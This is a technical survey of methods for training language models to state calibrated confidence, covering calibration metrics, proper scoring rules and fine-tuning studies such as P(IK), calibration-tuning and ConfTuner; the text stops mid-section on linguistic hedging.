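# Training language models to state calibrated confidence

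## Calibration and the scores that reward it

Language models' wrong answers tend to read as smoothly as their right ones. A partial remedy is for the model to attach a confidence to each answer, either a number such as 70% or a word such as "probably", so that readers can decide which answers to check. This helps only if the confidence reflects how likely the answer is to be right. A model's confidence is calibrated when about 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level.

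Since 2022, researchers have tried to train language models directly to state calibrated confidence. Some fine-tune a model on a record of its own right and wrong answers. Others use reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a numerical reward for each answer it tries, and include a penalty for misplaced confidence in that reward. Still others train models to hedge in ordinary prose. The measures used to score stated confidence come mainly from weather forecasting and educational testing, and the way they are calculated explains much of what goes right or wrong in training.

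### Three measures on ten answers

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write perfect calibration as a conditional probability:

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

The condition concerns groups of answers. A single answer is right or wrong, and no single outcome can show that 70% was the wrong number to attach to it. A finite test also never supplies enough answers at each exact confidence, so practical measures pool answers whose confidence is similar. Suppose a model answers ten questions and states only two levels of confidence:

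| Answer | Stated confidence | Right? | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.9 | no | 0.81 |
| 6 | 0.6 | yes | 0.16 |
| 7 | 0.6 | yes | 0.16 |
| 8 | 0.6 | no | 0.36 |
| 9 | 0.6 | no | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.6 | no | 0.36 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and share of right answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. In the 0.9 bin four of five answers are right, a gap of 0.1. In the 0.6 bin two of five are right, a gap of 0.2. Each bin holds half the answers, so ECE is 0.15. (Papers differ in how many bins they use and now and then in the formula. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, describe ECE with a squared gap, so figures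 from two papers are not always on one scale.)

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It can be calculated without bins by averaging the last column, which gives 0.225 here.

AUROC instead measures whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. It is the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the confidence cut-off changes, but it can also be calculated by pairing each right answer with each wrong one. Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, lower confidence in 2, and equal confidence in 10. Ties count half, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

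Now keep the ten answers fixed and change only what the model states about them:

| What the model states | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6, as above | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 in place of 0.9, and 0.4 in place of 0.6 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 every time | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 every time | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

In the third row, the model is right six times in ten and states 0.6 every time. Its calibration is perfect, but its stated confidence doesn't help a reader choose which of the ten answers to check. Weather forecasters call this case the climatological forecast, the long-run average for the place and date. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, remark that such forecasts are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness, meaning that they stay near the average.

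Calibration and discrimination (the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, which AUROC measures) can therefore change independently. The second row is perfectly calibrated but has the same ranking as the first. Histogram binning, one of the corrections after training that Guo and colleagues review, makes this change by replacing each bin's confidence with the accuracy observed in that bin.

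The Brier score responds to both calibration and discrimination. In the first row, 0.225 is 0.24, the score for always stating the average accuracy, minus 0.04 for separating a group that is 80% right from one that is 40% right, plus 0.025 for miscalibration. The 0.24 depends on accuracy. A model that is right nine times in ten and always states 0.9 scores 0.09 with no discrimination. A training method can therefore lower the Brier score just by making the model more accurate, and a paper that reports only the Brier score doesn't show whether accuracy, calibration or discrimination improved.

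### Proper scoring rules

A training method needs a score that it can hand out answer by answer, and the score should make honesty the best policy. Let p be the true chance that an answer is right and q the confidence that the model states. A scoring rule assigns a loss to each pair of stated confidence and outcome. The rule is proper if no q has a lower expected loss than q = p, and strictly proper if every other q has a higher one. (Many authors, Gneiting and Raftery among them, treat the score as a reward and maximize it. Only the sign changes.)

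For the Brier score the proof takes one line. The answer is right with probability p, at a loss of (1 − q)², and wrong with probability 1 − p, at a loss of q². The expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term does not depend on q, and the first is zero at q = p and positive everywhere else, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

The log score charges −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Its expected value is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), and the derivative with respect to q is

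(q − p) / (q(1 − q)).

This is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above p, so the expected loss falls until q reaches p and then rises. The log score is also strictly proper.

Absolute error, |q − outcome|, looks like a harmless cousin of the Brier score, but it fails. Its expected value is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, which equals p + q(1 − 2p), a straight line in q. When p is above one half the line slopes down and the best statement is 1.0. When p is below one half the best statement is 0. A model that minimizes absolute error will round every opinion to certainty. With a true chance of 0.6 the expected losses are:

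| Stated confidence | Brier score | Log score | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | infinite | 0.40 |

Ma and colleagues (2026) reward a model with the negative absolute difference between its confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) note that this reward is not proper, so a model trained on it may not end up calibrated.

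The table also shows that the two proper rules treat overconfidence differently. The Brier loss on one answer never exceeds 1. The log loss has no upper limit and is infinite for a wrong answer given with full confidence, so people who train with it usually clip it. Whether the loss is bounded will matter again when a reward for correctness is added.

There are infinitely many other proper rules. Gneiting and Raftery give a general formula for the well-behaved ones, written as rewards. For any convex function G on the interval from 0 to 1, the reward is G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q) when the answer is right and G(q) − qG′(q) when it is wrong. If G is strictly convex, the rule is strictly proper. With G(q) = −q(1 − q), the rewards are −(1 − q)² and −q², which is the Brier score with its sign reversed. The choice of G determines how heavily an error of a given size is penalized in different parts of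 the scale, so a designer can penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse.

ECE is not on this list, because minimizing it can favor a constant forecast over the true probabilities. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Wu and Hu, 2025) gives an example in which the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who reports each one exactly gets an unbinned ECE of at least 1/3, because no two reports are equal and each is compared with a single outcome of 0 or 1. A forecaster who always says 0.5 gets an ECE near zero on a large sample. Binning reduces the effect but does not remove the incentive to give the same forecast every time. The paper proves that replacing all of a forecaster's statements with their average never increases the error measured by ECE, its binned versions or the other calibration measures known before the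 paper's own, whatever the outcomes. In the ten-answer table, replacing every statement with the average, 0.75, leaves ECE at 0.15 but raises the Brier score from 0.225 to 0.2625.

Hartline and colleagues also construct a calibration measure without this defect, by splitting the forecasts into two bins at a random point and adding the squares of the two total errors. This measure works for a batch of forecasts judged together. When forecasts and outcomes alternate, *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) proves that no measure can both be exactly truthful and reliably separate calibrated forecasters from miscalibrated ones. For training, it is simpler to use a proper scoring rule as the reward and keep ECE for evaluation.

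### Origins in forecasting and testing

In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) tried to stop weather forecasters from "playing the system" by issuing the forecast that would score best instead of the one they believed. His original score adds the squared errors for rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2, twice the range of the modern version. The ten forecasts in his example score 0.19, while forecasting a 30% chance of rain each time, the actual frequency in the sample, scores 0.42. Brier also saw that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies does not establish that the forecasts are useful, because one must also know how often the forecaster gives probabilities near 0% or 100%.

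The same idea also emerged in educational testing. *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures* (Shuford, Albert and Massengill, 1966) gives a method for generating a practically unlimited number of marking schemes under which a student maximizes the expected mark only by reporting honest degrees of belief. The second half of the paper considers students who must supply the answer as well as the probability, as a language model must, and shows that a small change to the scheme is enough to handle this case. Tan and colleagues interpret the change as a constant bonus for supplying the right answer.

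McCarthy characterized proper scoring rules in general terms in 1956. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), Savage's 1971 paper made them a foundation for the theory of subjective probability. Papers on language models usually cite Gneiting and Raftery's 2007 journal article.

### Where to read a model's confidence

The scores take a number q as given. A language model offers several candidates for it, and they can disagree.

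A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so one measure of its confidence is the probability of the tokens in its answer. If the provider does not reveal these probabilities, sampling the same question several times and counting how often an answer recurs gives an estimate. A variant is to ask the model whether its proposed answer is true and take the probability of the token "True". The model can also state its confidence in its reply, either as a number, which papers call verbalized confidence, or by hedging in words. Finally, one can train an extra component to output the probability that the answer is right. This can be a separate classifier that reads the question and answer, or a small output head attached to the model's internal activations.

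Token probabilities were the natural first choice for measuring confidence, because they are fairly well calibrated in models fresh from training on raw text. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which turns such a model into a chat assistant, worsens this calibration. It shifts probability toward the replies people prefer, without keeping the probabilities in line with how often each answer is correct. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) observe a further problem with reasoning models. These models have usually reached an answer during their written reasoning, so the token probabilities of the final answer are high whether or not the answer is correct.

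Tian and colleagues compared these readings of confidence in 2023 on chat models, without fine-tuning them for confidence. For ChatGPT on SciQ, a set of school science questions, agreement among ten samples gave an ECE of 0.256. Prompting the model for four guesses, each with a probability, lowered it to 0.065. Across models and datasets, stated numbers often cut ECE by about half, though less consistently for the open model Llama-2-70B-Chat. On TruthfulQA, which targets popular misconceptions, ChatGPT's best numerical prompt still gave an ECE of 0.203.

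That result did much to lead researchers to study stated confidence, but the better prompt hardly improved discrimination. On the same SciQ questions, the paper's measure of how well accuracy rises when the least confident answers are discarded went from 0.752 to 0.763. The prompt had mostly brought the overall level of stated confidence closer to the model's actual accuracy.

The researchers also let ChatGPT express its confidence by choosing from phrases such as "Almost certain" and "Likely", and turned the phrases into numbers in two ways. With the meanings that 123 people had given in a survey, ECE on SciQ was 0.166. With each phrase set to the model's actual accuracy when using it, on held-out questions, ECE was 0.064. The phrases carried usable information about the model's accuracy, but people's interpretations of them did not match that accuracy.

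### What training can and cannot see

Supervised fine-tuning shows the model a prompt and a target reply and raises the probability of each token in the target. To teach confidence this way, somebody has to decide beforehand which number or hedge belongs in the target.

Reinforcement learning needs only a reward for whatever the model produces, not a target. Most of the work on calibration uses GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm that DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question, the model generates a group of responses, 64 in the original experiments. The algorithm gives each response a reward, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the response's advantage, applies to all of its tokens. Training makes the tokens of above-average responses more likely and those of below-average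 responses less likely. A limit on the size of each step and an optional penalty for drifting from a reference model keep training stable.

The standard reward for reasoning tasks is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Papers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), though "correctness-only reward" describes it better. Suppose two of eight responses to a hard question are right, both by lucky guesses. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives each lucky guess an advantage of 1.73. On an easier question, where six of eight responses are right because the model can work out the answer, each right response has an advantage of only 0.58. Lucky guesses and worked-out answers earn the same reward, but after normalization each lucky guess here has three times the advantage.

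A correctness-only reward ignores stated confidence. Tan and colleagues write a general reward as two functions of the confidence c, where f(c) is the reward for a right answer and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. Under the correctness-only reward, f is always 1 and g is always 0, so the expected reward is p, the probability that the answer is right, for every c. This rule is technically proper, because no stated confidence has a higher expected reward than the honest one, but it is not strictly proper, because every other stated confidence does equally well. Two right responses, one at 55% and one at 99%, get identical advantages. "I don't know" gets 0, the same as a wrong answer, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected reward. Later schemes change this by penalizing wrong answers.

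*Decision-Theoretic Psychometrics* (Shuford and Massengill, 1966) worked out students' best test-taking strategy under six scoring methods and found that only scoring honest probabilities satisfactorily separated guessing from real knowledge. Language models trained only on correctness show what can happen without such scoring. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages, Damani and colleagues' model was right 63.0% of the time, with an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with that accuracy would get the same ECE and AUROC by stating 100% confidence every time.

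## Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own right and wrong answers, 2022 to 2025

Nobody can look up what confidence a language model ought to state in a fine-tuning target. The usual solution is to give the model a test and derive the targets from its results:

1. Ask the model questions with known answers and record its replies, one or several per question.
2. Grade each reply as right or wrong, by comparing strings or by asking another language model.
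3. Turn the grades into a confidence target.
4. Fine-tune the model to produce that target when it sees the question, or the question together with its own answer.

The methods differ mainly in step 3. Each grade is 0 or 1, but a useful target is often something like 70%, so a method needs a way to pool grades.

A model fine-tuned to write "100%" after its right answers and "0%" after its wrong ones does not learn to state calibrated confidence. Suppose ten questions look alike to the model and it gets six of them right. The training teaches it to write "100%" with probability 0.6 and "0%" with probability 0.4. The correct confidence, 60%, is now in the token probabilities, but the reader sees only the text, and a model that always writes its most probable token will write "100%" for all ten questions.

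Researchers had tried two solutions by the middle of 2022. One is to pool the grades beforehand and put the resulting number into the target text. The other is to read the confidence from a probability inside the model instead of from its text. With this second method, 0/1 grades are enough because the usual training loss is the log score.

### Accuracy on a type of question as the target

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, based confidence targets on the model's accuracy on each type of question. They used the 175-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-3 and wrote 21 arithmetic tasks for it, called CalibratedMath. They divided each task into sub-tasks by number of digits and number format, and GPT-3's accuracy varied widely between sub-tasks. For each training sub-task, they recorded GPT-3's answers to 100 questions and gave all 100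 the same target, GPT-3's accuracy on that sub-task. If GPT-3 got 44% of such questions right, the target for each was "44%", whether or not its answer was right. This produced about 10,000 examples.

The researchers acknowledge that the targets are crude. They give the example of 10 × 10 = 100, which could get a low confidence target merely because GPT-3 failed at most two-digit multiplications. The crude targets also limited how long they could train the model. After about 2,700 examples, it was still getting better at reproducing the targets, but its Brier score against the actual outcomes had stopped improving or was getting worse, so they stopped training.

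The training questions all involved addition or subtraction. The researchers then tested the model on two new groups of tasks. "Multi-answer" questions have many right answers (name any prime number below 208, for instance), and GPT-3's median accuracy on them was 65%, against 21% on the training tasks. "Multiply-divide" questions have one right answer and were somewhat harder than the training questions. To stay calibrated on Multi-answer, the model would have to state much higher confidence than was typical in its training examples.

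Lower numbers are better throughout the table. Calibration error is ECE computed with bins that each hold the same number of answers. The last row shows the results of always stating the same confidence, the value with the best Brier score on the training set.

| Source of the confidence | Multi-answer, Brier | Multi-answer, calibration error | Multiply-divide, Brier | Multiply-divide, calibration error |
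|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number, fine-tuned | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Stated word, fine-tuned | 0.290 | 0.240 | 0.127 | 0.106 |
| Probability of "True", fine-tuned | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| Probability of the answer, no fine-tuning | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| The same number every time | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

The stated numbers were clearly the best of the five methods on Multi-answer, though still too low on average. They were the worst on Multiply-divide, where their Brier score only matched the constant's and their calibration error was more than twice as large. Lin and colleagues conclude that stated confidence generalizes reasonably well to both groups, which seems too favorable a reading of the Multiply-divide results.

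A further experiment suggests why transfer was uneven. When the researchers trained on Multiply-divide instead, the model's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.407 on Multi-answer and a Brier score of 0.363, hardly better than that of the untrained answer probabilities. Targets above 50% had been rare in that training set, and the fine-tuned model seemed to write only numbers that had occurred as targets, so it could produce few high numbers.

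Fine-tuning may not have taught GPT-3 much that was new. With 50 training examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, GPT-3 was almost as well calibrated as the fine-tuned model. The researchers take this as a sign that GPT-3 already represented something about how likely its answers were to be correct. They did not measure any effect on accuracy, because they kept GPT-3's original answers fixed and trained it only to state its confidence in them.

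### Success rate on a single question as the target

Pooling over question types works for arithmetic, where a program can generate 100 questions of equal difficulty, but it is hard to do for trivia. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) instead had the model answer each question 30 times and used the group success rate, the share of those answers that were right. This Anthropic study used the company's own models, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters.

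The researchers attached a small output head to the model and trained it, along with the rest of the model, to predict from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly. They called the prediction P(IK), for "I know". If 20 of the 30 answers to a question were right, the training set contained 20 copies of the question with the label "I know" and 10 copies with the label "I don't know". For a prediction q, the average loss over these copies is

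−(2/3) ln q − (1/3) ln(1 − q),

which is the expected log score for a true chance of 2/3 and is lowest at q = 2/3. The researchers also tried training the model to state its confidence in words, in steps of 10%. They had hoped that this version would adapt better to new tasks when given a few examples in the prompt, saw no major gains in early experiments, and went on with the output head.

They first trained the head on trivia questions alone (from a set called TriviaQA) and then on four tasks together: trivia, arithmetic, writing Python functions, and LAMBADA, in which the model fills in a missing word in a story. They left GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, out of both training sets. These are the results for the largest model:

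| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier, trained on trivia | Brier, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

(For these scores a question counts as known if more than half of the sampled answers were right. That makes the Brier score a little harsh: a correct prediction of 0.6 still earns a loss of 0.16.)

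The head trained on trivia ranked arithmetic questions very well, with an AUROC of 0.928, but its probabilities were far off, with a Brier score more than four times as high as after training on arithmetic. On LAMBADA, it predicted low values for nearly every question, and its Brier score was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always predicting 50%. Predictions on new tasks were generally too low, although on GSM8K, training on four tasks instead of one turned underconfidence into overconfidence. Larger models transferred better than small ones, as measured by AUROC.

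The predictions also responded sensibly to extra information in the prompt, even though the training questions had never included any. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the largest model predicted an 18% chance that it would answer correctly. The prediction rose to 78% when the Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question. Hints for mathematics problems also raised the predictions, and correct hints raised them more than incorrect ones.

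As in the GPT-3 experiments, there was no effect on accuracy to report, because the graded answers came from the model before this fine-tuning. The head only predicted how good those answers would be.

### One graded answer per question

Sampling 30 answers to every question is expensive, especially if a person has to grade them. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) used only one answer per question in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*. They showed the model the question and its own answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and took the probability of "yes" as the confidence. Training then increased the probability of "yes" after right answers and of "no" after wrong ones.

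They used three common open models, LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B, along with the chat version of each. They trained on about 20,000 questions from 16 existing datasets and tested on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark with 57 subjects, in both its usual multiple-choice form and an open-ended form without the answer options. GPT-3.5 Turbo graded the open-ended answers. In a check on five subjects, the model's accuracy based on these grades differed from its accuracy based on human grades by an average of 8.7 percentage points, so a fair number of the grades must have been wrong.

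The paper compares three ways of training on the same grades:

- A **probe** is a small neural network that reads the model's last-layer activations. The model itself does not change.
- **Low-rank fine-tuning** (LoRA) leaves the original weights in place and adds small trainable matrices to them. The model can thus change its internal activations to make them more informative about correctness, at a fraction of the cost of full fine-tuning. A small network again reads off the confidence.
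- **Low-rank fine-tuning with a prompt** drops the separate network and uses the yes-or-no question described above.

On multiple-choice questions, all three beat prompting without training. On open-ended questions the probe was not good enough, and the researchers needed both low-rank fine-tuning and the prompt. Among the methods without training, sampling ten answers and measuring their agreement gave good calibration but was very weak at separating right answers from wrong ones. Asking the model for a number separated them about as well as the weaker trained methods did, but its calibration stayed poor even after a correction fitted on held-out data. On open-ended questions, even the best model without this fine-tuning, in a comparison that included the stronger LLaMA-3, had a far lower AUROC than fine-tuned LLaMA-2 7B.

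*Calibration-Tuning*, an earlier workshop paper by the same group (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024), gives exact figures for multiple-choice questions. For LLaMA-2 7B, the ECE was 22.7% for the probabilities of the answer tokens, 20.3% for a probe, 15.3% for the yes-or-no question without confidence training, and 12.1% with it. Much of the improvement over token probabilities came from asking the question, and confidence training lowered the ECE by a further 3.2 percentage points.

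In a test that varied the number of graded answers from 200 to 20,000, about 1,000 were enough to beat the untrained methods. More data kept helping, but the gains shrank after about 5,000. Adding a penalty for drifting from the original model's answers cut average ECE over the six models from 29.9% to 10.8%, while AUROC hardly changed (70.2% without the penalty and 71.6% with it).

The trained confidence carried over to several kinds of new question. There were almost no social-science questions in the training data, but the confidence was about as good on social science as on other subjects. Models trained on multiple-choice questions did well on open-ended ones and the reverse, although going from multiple choice to open-ended was harder. The researchers also tried 62 easy programming problems:

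| Model | Problems solved | ECE, untrained | ECE, trained | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.4% | 70.2% | 21.4% | 66.2% | 85.1% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 21.0% | 52.7% | 56.1% | 47.1% | 70.2% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 3.2% | 41.0% | 46.4% | 56.9% | 80.0% |

Discrimination improved for every model, but calibration improved for only one, much as in the experiments with P(IK). LLaMA-2 answered only two of the 62 problems correctly (3.2%), so its AUROC of 80% depends on how those two answers rank among sixty wrong ones. The Mistral results, with 17 and 13 right answers, are somewhat better evidence.

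Kapoor and colleagues also gave 181 people a multiple-choice exam and showed them Mistral's answers with some form of confidence. Each condition had about 20 people. Participants followed the trained confidence when deciding whether to agree with the model, and mostly ignored random numbers. The scores helped the weakest participants more than they raised average performance.

### A loss that needs no confidence labels

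The output head and the yes-or-no question both produce a probability that a program can read, but a person chatting with a model sees only text. In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) returned to stated confidence and found a way to train it from 0/1 grades without choosing a target confidence beforehand.

The model writes its answer and then "Confidence:", followed by one of the tokens 0, 1, …, N, where token i stands for a confidence of i/N. Just before writing this token, the model has a probability for each candidate. Let qᵢ be the probability of token i, after rescaling so that the confidence tokens sum to 1, and let y be 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The loss, which the paper calls the tokenized Brier score, is

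L = Σᵢ qᵢ (y − i/N)².

Each term is the Brier score that the model would get for writing token i, weighted by how likely it is to write it. If the answer is right with probability p, the identity that proves the ordinary Brier score proper gives the expected loss

p(1 − p) + Σᵢ qᵢ (i/N − p)².

The model can't reduce p(1 − p). The sum is a weighted average of squared distances from p, so it is smallest when all the weight is on the smallest squared distance. The model therefore does best by putting all its probability on the confidence token closest to p. With 101 tokens and a true chance of 0.667, that token is 67.

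Three tokens are enough to see how this works without labels. Let them stand for 0, 0.5 and 1, and take again ten questions that look alike to the model, of which it gets six right:

| Token | Loss after a right answer | Loss after a wrong answer | Average over six right and four wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

For any single answer, the best token is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. But 0.5 is never more than 0.5 away from the best value, and over the ten answers it has the lowest loss by a wide margin. Training the model to imitate "1" after right answers and "0" after wrong ones would give the three tokens probabilities of 0.4, 0 and 0.6, and an average loss of 0.48. The results differ because ordinary imitation treats the tokens as unrelated symbols, whereas this loss accounts for 0.5 lying between 0 and 1.

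Gradient descent changes the model's score for token i in proportion to qᵢ(L − cᵢ), where qᵢ is the token's probability, cᵢ is its loss and L is the average loss, so scores rise for tokens with below-average loss. If each token starts with a probability of 1/3, a right answer changes the scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 by −0.19, +0.06 and +0.14 (times the step size), and a wrong answer changes them by +0.14, +0.06 and −0.19. Over six right and four wrong answers, the changes add up to −0.61 for 0, +0.56 for 0.5 and +0.06 for 1. The token 0.5 gains the most because every answer raises its score, while right and wrong answers move the scores of 0 and 1 in opposite directions.

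The pooling now happens inside the model, across questions that it cannot tell apart. The guarantee could therefore fail if the model memorized its training questions. It could then write 1 after each right answer and 0 after each wrong one, and reach a loss of zero without learning anything useful for new questions. With 2,000 training answers and two or three passes over them, the model probably had little opportunity to do this.

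Li and colleagues trained three open chat models on HotpotQA, with one answer per question, and tested them on HotpotQA and four other sets: GSM8K, TriviaQA, StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning) and TruthfulQA. Training took four minutes on four graphics processors. Each cell gives the value before and after training, and the averages are over all five sets:

| Model | ECE on HotpotQA | Average ECE | Average AUROC | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Accuracy on StrategyQA |
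|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480 → 0.041 | 0.277 → 0.108 | 0.59 → 0.67 | 36.2% → 33.2% | 71.1% → 66.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.631 → 0.421 | 0.378 → 0.287 | 0.62 → 0.69 | 29.0% → 28.6% | 70.8% → 67.6% |
| Ministral-8B | 0.677 → 0.103 | 0.439 → 0.188 | 0.52 → 0.68 | 31.6% → 30.4% | 67.7% → 62.0% |

The paper describes accuracy as comparable to that of the original models, which is fair for most of the sets. Accuracy on those sets changed by three points or less, apart from a five-point gain for Ministral on TruthfulQA. On StrategyQA, all three models lost three to six points.

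The proof shows that the loss is lowest at the honest confidence, but it doesn't guarantee that training gets there. On HotpotQA, Qwen's stated confidence was still about 42 points away from its accuracy after training. Li and colleagues acknowledge that calibration in practice also depends on the data, the model and the optimization.

When the untrained Llama model was asked whether its answer was true, the probability it assigned to "True" had an average AUROC of 0.669 and an average ECE of 0.343. After ConfTuner training, the model's stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.674 and an average ECE of 0.108. For this model, then, most of the information that separates right from wrong answers was already available without training. ConfTuner trained the model to express that information in its written output and improved its calibration. When the trained model had to state its confidence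 before answering, average ECE rose to 0.177 and AUROC fell to 0.64, so having the written answer seems to help the model judge whether it is right.

Transfer to other datasets depended on the training set. A Llama model trained on GSM8K had an ECE of 0.231 on HotpotQA, about half the untrained model's 0.480 but well above the 0.041 of the model trained on HotpotQA. Transfer to other ways of expressing confidence went better. When the three models were trained on percentages and then asked for "high", "medium" or "low", their average AUROCs were 0.63 to 0.66, up from 0.52 to 0.57 before training. Li and colleagues also trained Llama to give the confidence for answers written by GPT-4o, a larger model that they could not fine-tune in this way. Llama's average ECE was 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence.

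### Targets that go stale

All these methods grade the answers of one version of a model, and fine-tuning then produces a different version, whose accuracy may differ. Suppose a model gets 40% of a certain kind of question right and learns to state 40% confidence, but the same or later training raises its accuracy to 60%. It may still state 40%, exactly as it was trained to, and so be underconfident by 20 points.

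In their workshop paper on calibration-tuning, Kapoor and colleagues normally let the original model write the answers and used the fine-tuned weights only to produce the confidence. The model that answers is then the same one whose answers were graded, and confidence training cannot affect accuracy. When they had the fine-tuned model write the answers too, accuracy fell from 49.3% to 47.0% and ECE rose from 12.1% to 13.6%, a modest loss that occurred despite the penalty for drifting from the original model. But low-rank fine-tuning for a single purpose changes a model little compared with its main training. In their later paper, Kapoor and colleagues describe training a single model to do both jobs as a hard problem, since the correctness labels would change as the model learned.

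ConfTuner uses the same model to answer questions and state confidence, which is how it could lose accuracy on StrategyQA. Its grades can also go out of date when the model changes, but it needs only one graded answer per question, so making a new set takes little compute.

Later training for unrelated purposes can also undo calibration. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) measured stated confidence on TruthfulQA before and after fine-tuning on other tasks. The Brier score generally rose, meaning it got worse, and it rose most under standard supervised fine-tuning. The paper's method, which adjusts the learning rate to the loss, limited the increase to 9.1 points. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) followed twelve confidence measures through ten epochs (passes over the training data) of fine-tuning. It found that their quality could change considerably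 from one epoch to the next, and that the best measure at one point was not always the best a little later. A developer who calibrates a model and then keeps training it would have to recheck its calibration.

The obvious remedy is to keep grading new answers while the model trains. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) does this by periodically loading the latest weights into a system that samples new answers, then recalculating the success rates from them. This requires repeated sampling during training, whereas the fine-tuning methods sample only once. Reinforcement learning already samples repeatedly because it learns from the current model's new answers. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) uses the same algorithm, GRPO, both offline, training confidence on recorded attempts by the untrained model, and online, training it on the model's own current attempts.

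Researchers still fine-tune models on fixed targets to prepare them for reinforcement learning. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) samples 50 answers per question once to produce these targets, which takes about 147 GPU-hours. The same targets can then be reused for fine-tuning before any of several reinforcement learning methods.

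## Training hedges in prose that readers can rely on, 2022 to 2026

A scoring rule can use a stated confidence of 70% as it stands. It can't use "likely" until somebody decides which probability the word stands for, and careful people decide differently. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, and Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, both took a conversion table from research on how people understand such words. The two tables share four phrases:

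| Phrase | Band and colleagues | Eikema and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | 75% | 55–70% |
| Possible | 30% | 40–55% |
| Unlikely | 15% | 20–30% |
| Almost impossible | 5% | 10–20% |

The first figure falls outside the second range in every row, so a model perfectly calibrated under one table would be miscalibrated for a reader who follows the other.

Long answers are also difficult because they contain several claims, each with its own chance of being right. A short biography may give a birth year, two employers and a prize, and one confidence number for the whole paragraph would not show a reader which of them to check. Training on prose therefore needs a human or simulated reader to turn the text into a judgment that the trainer can compare with the truth. If the reader is simulated, the training depends heavily on whether its judgments match those people would make from the same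 text.

### A predictor that sets the tone

An early approach left the chatbot's answer alone and changed only how confident it sounded. Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, applied it to BlenderBot, a chatbot from Facebook with 2.7 billion parameters. (A journal published the paper in 2022.) The method has three parts:

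1. A small predictor reads the chatbot's internal activations and estimates the chance that its answer is right. The researchers trained it on BlenderBot's answers to 50,000 trivia questions.
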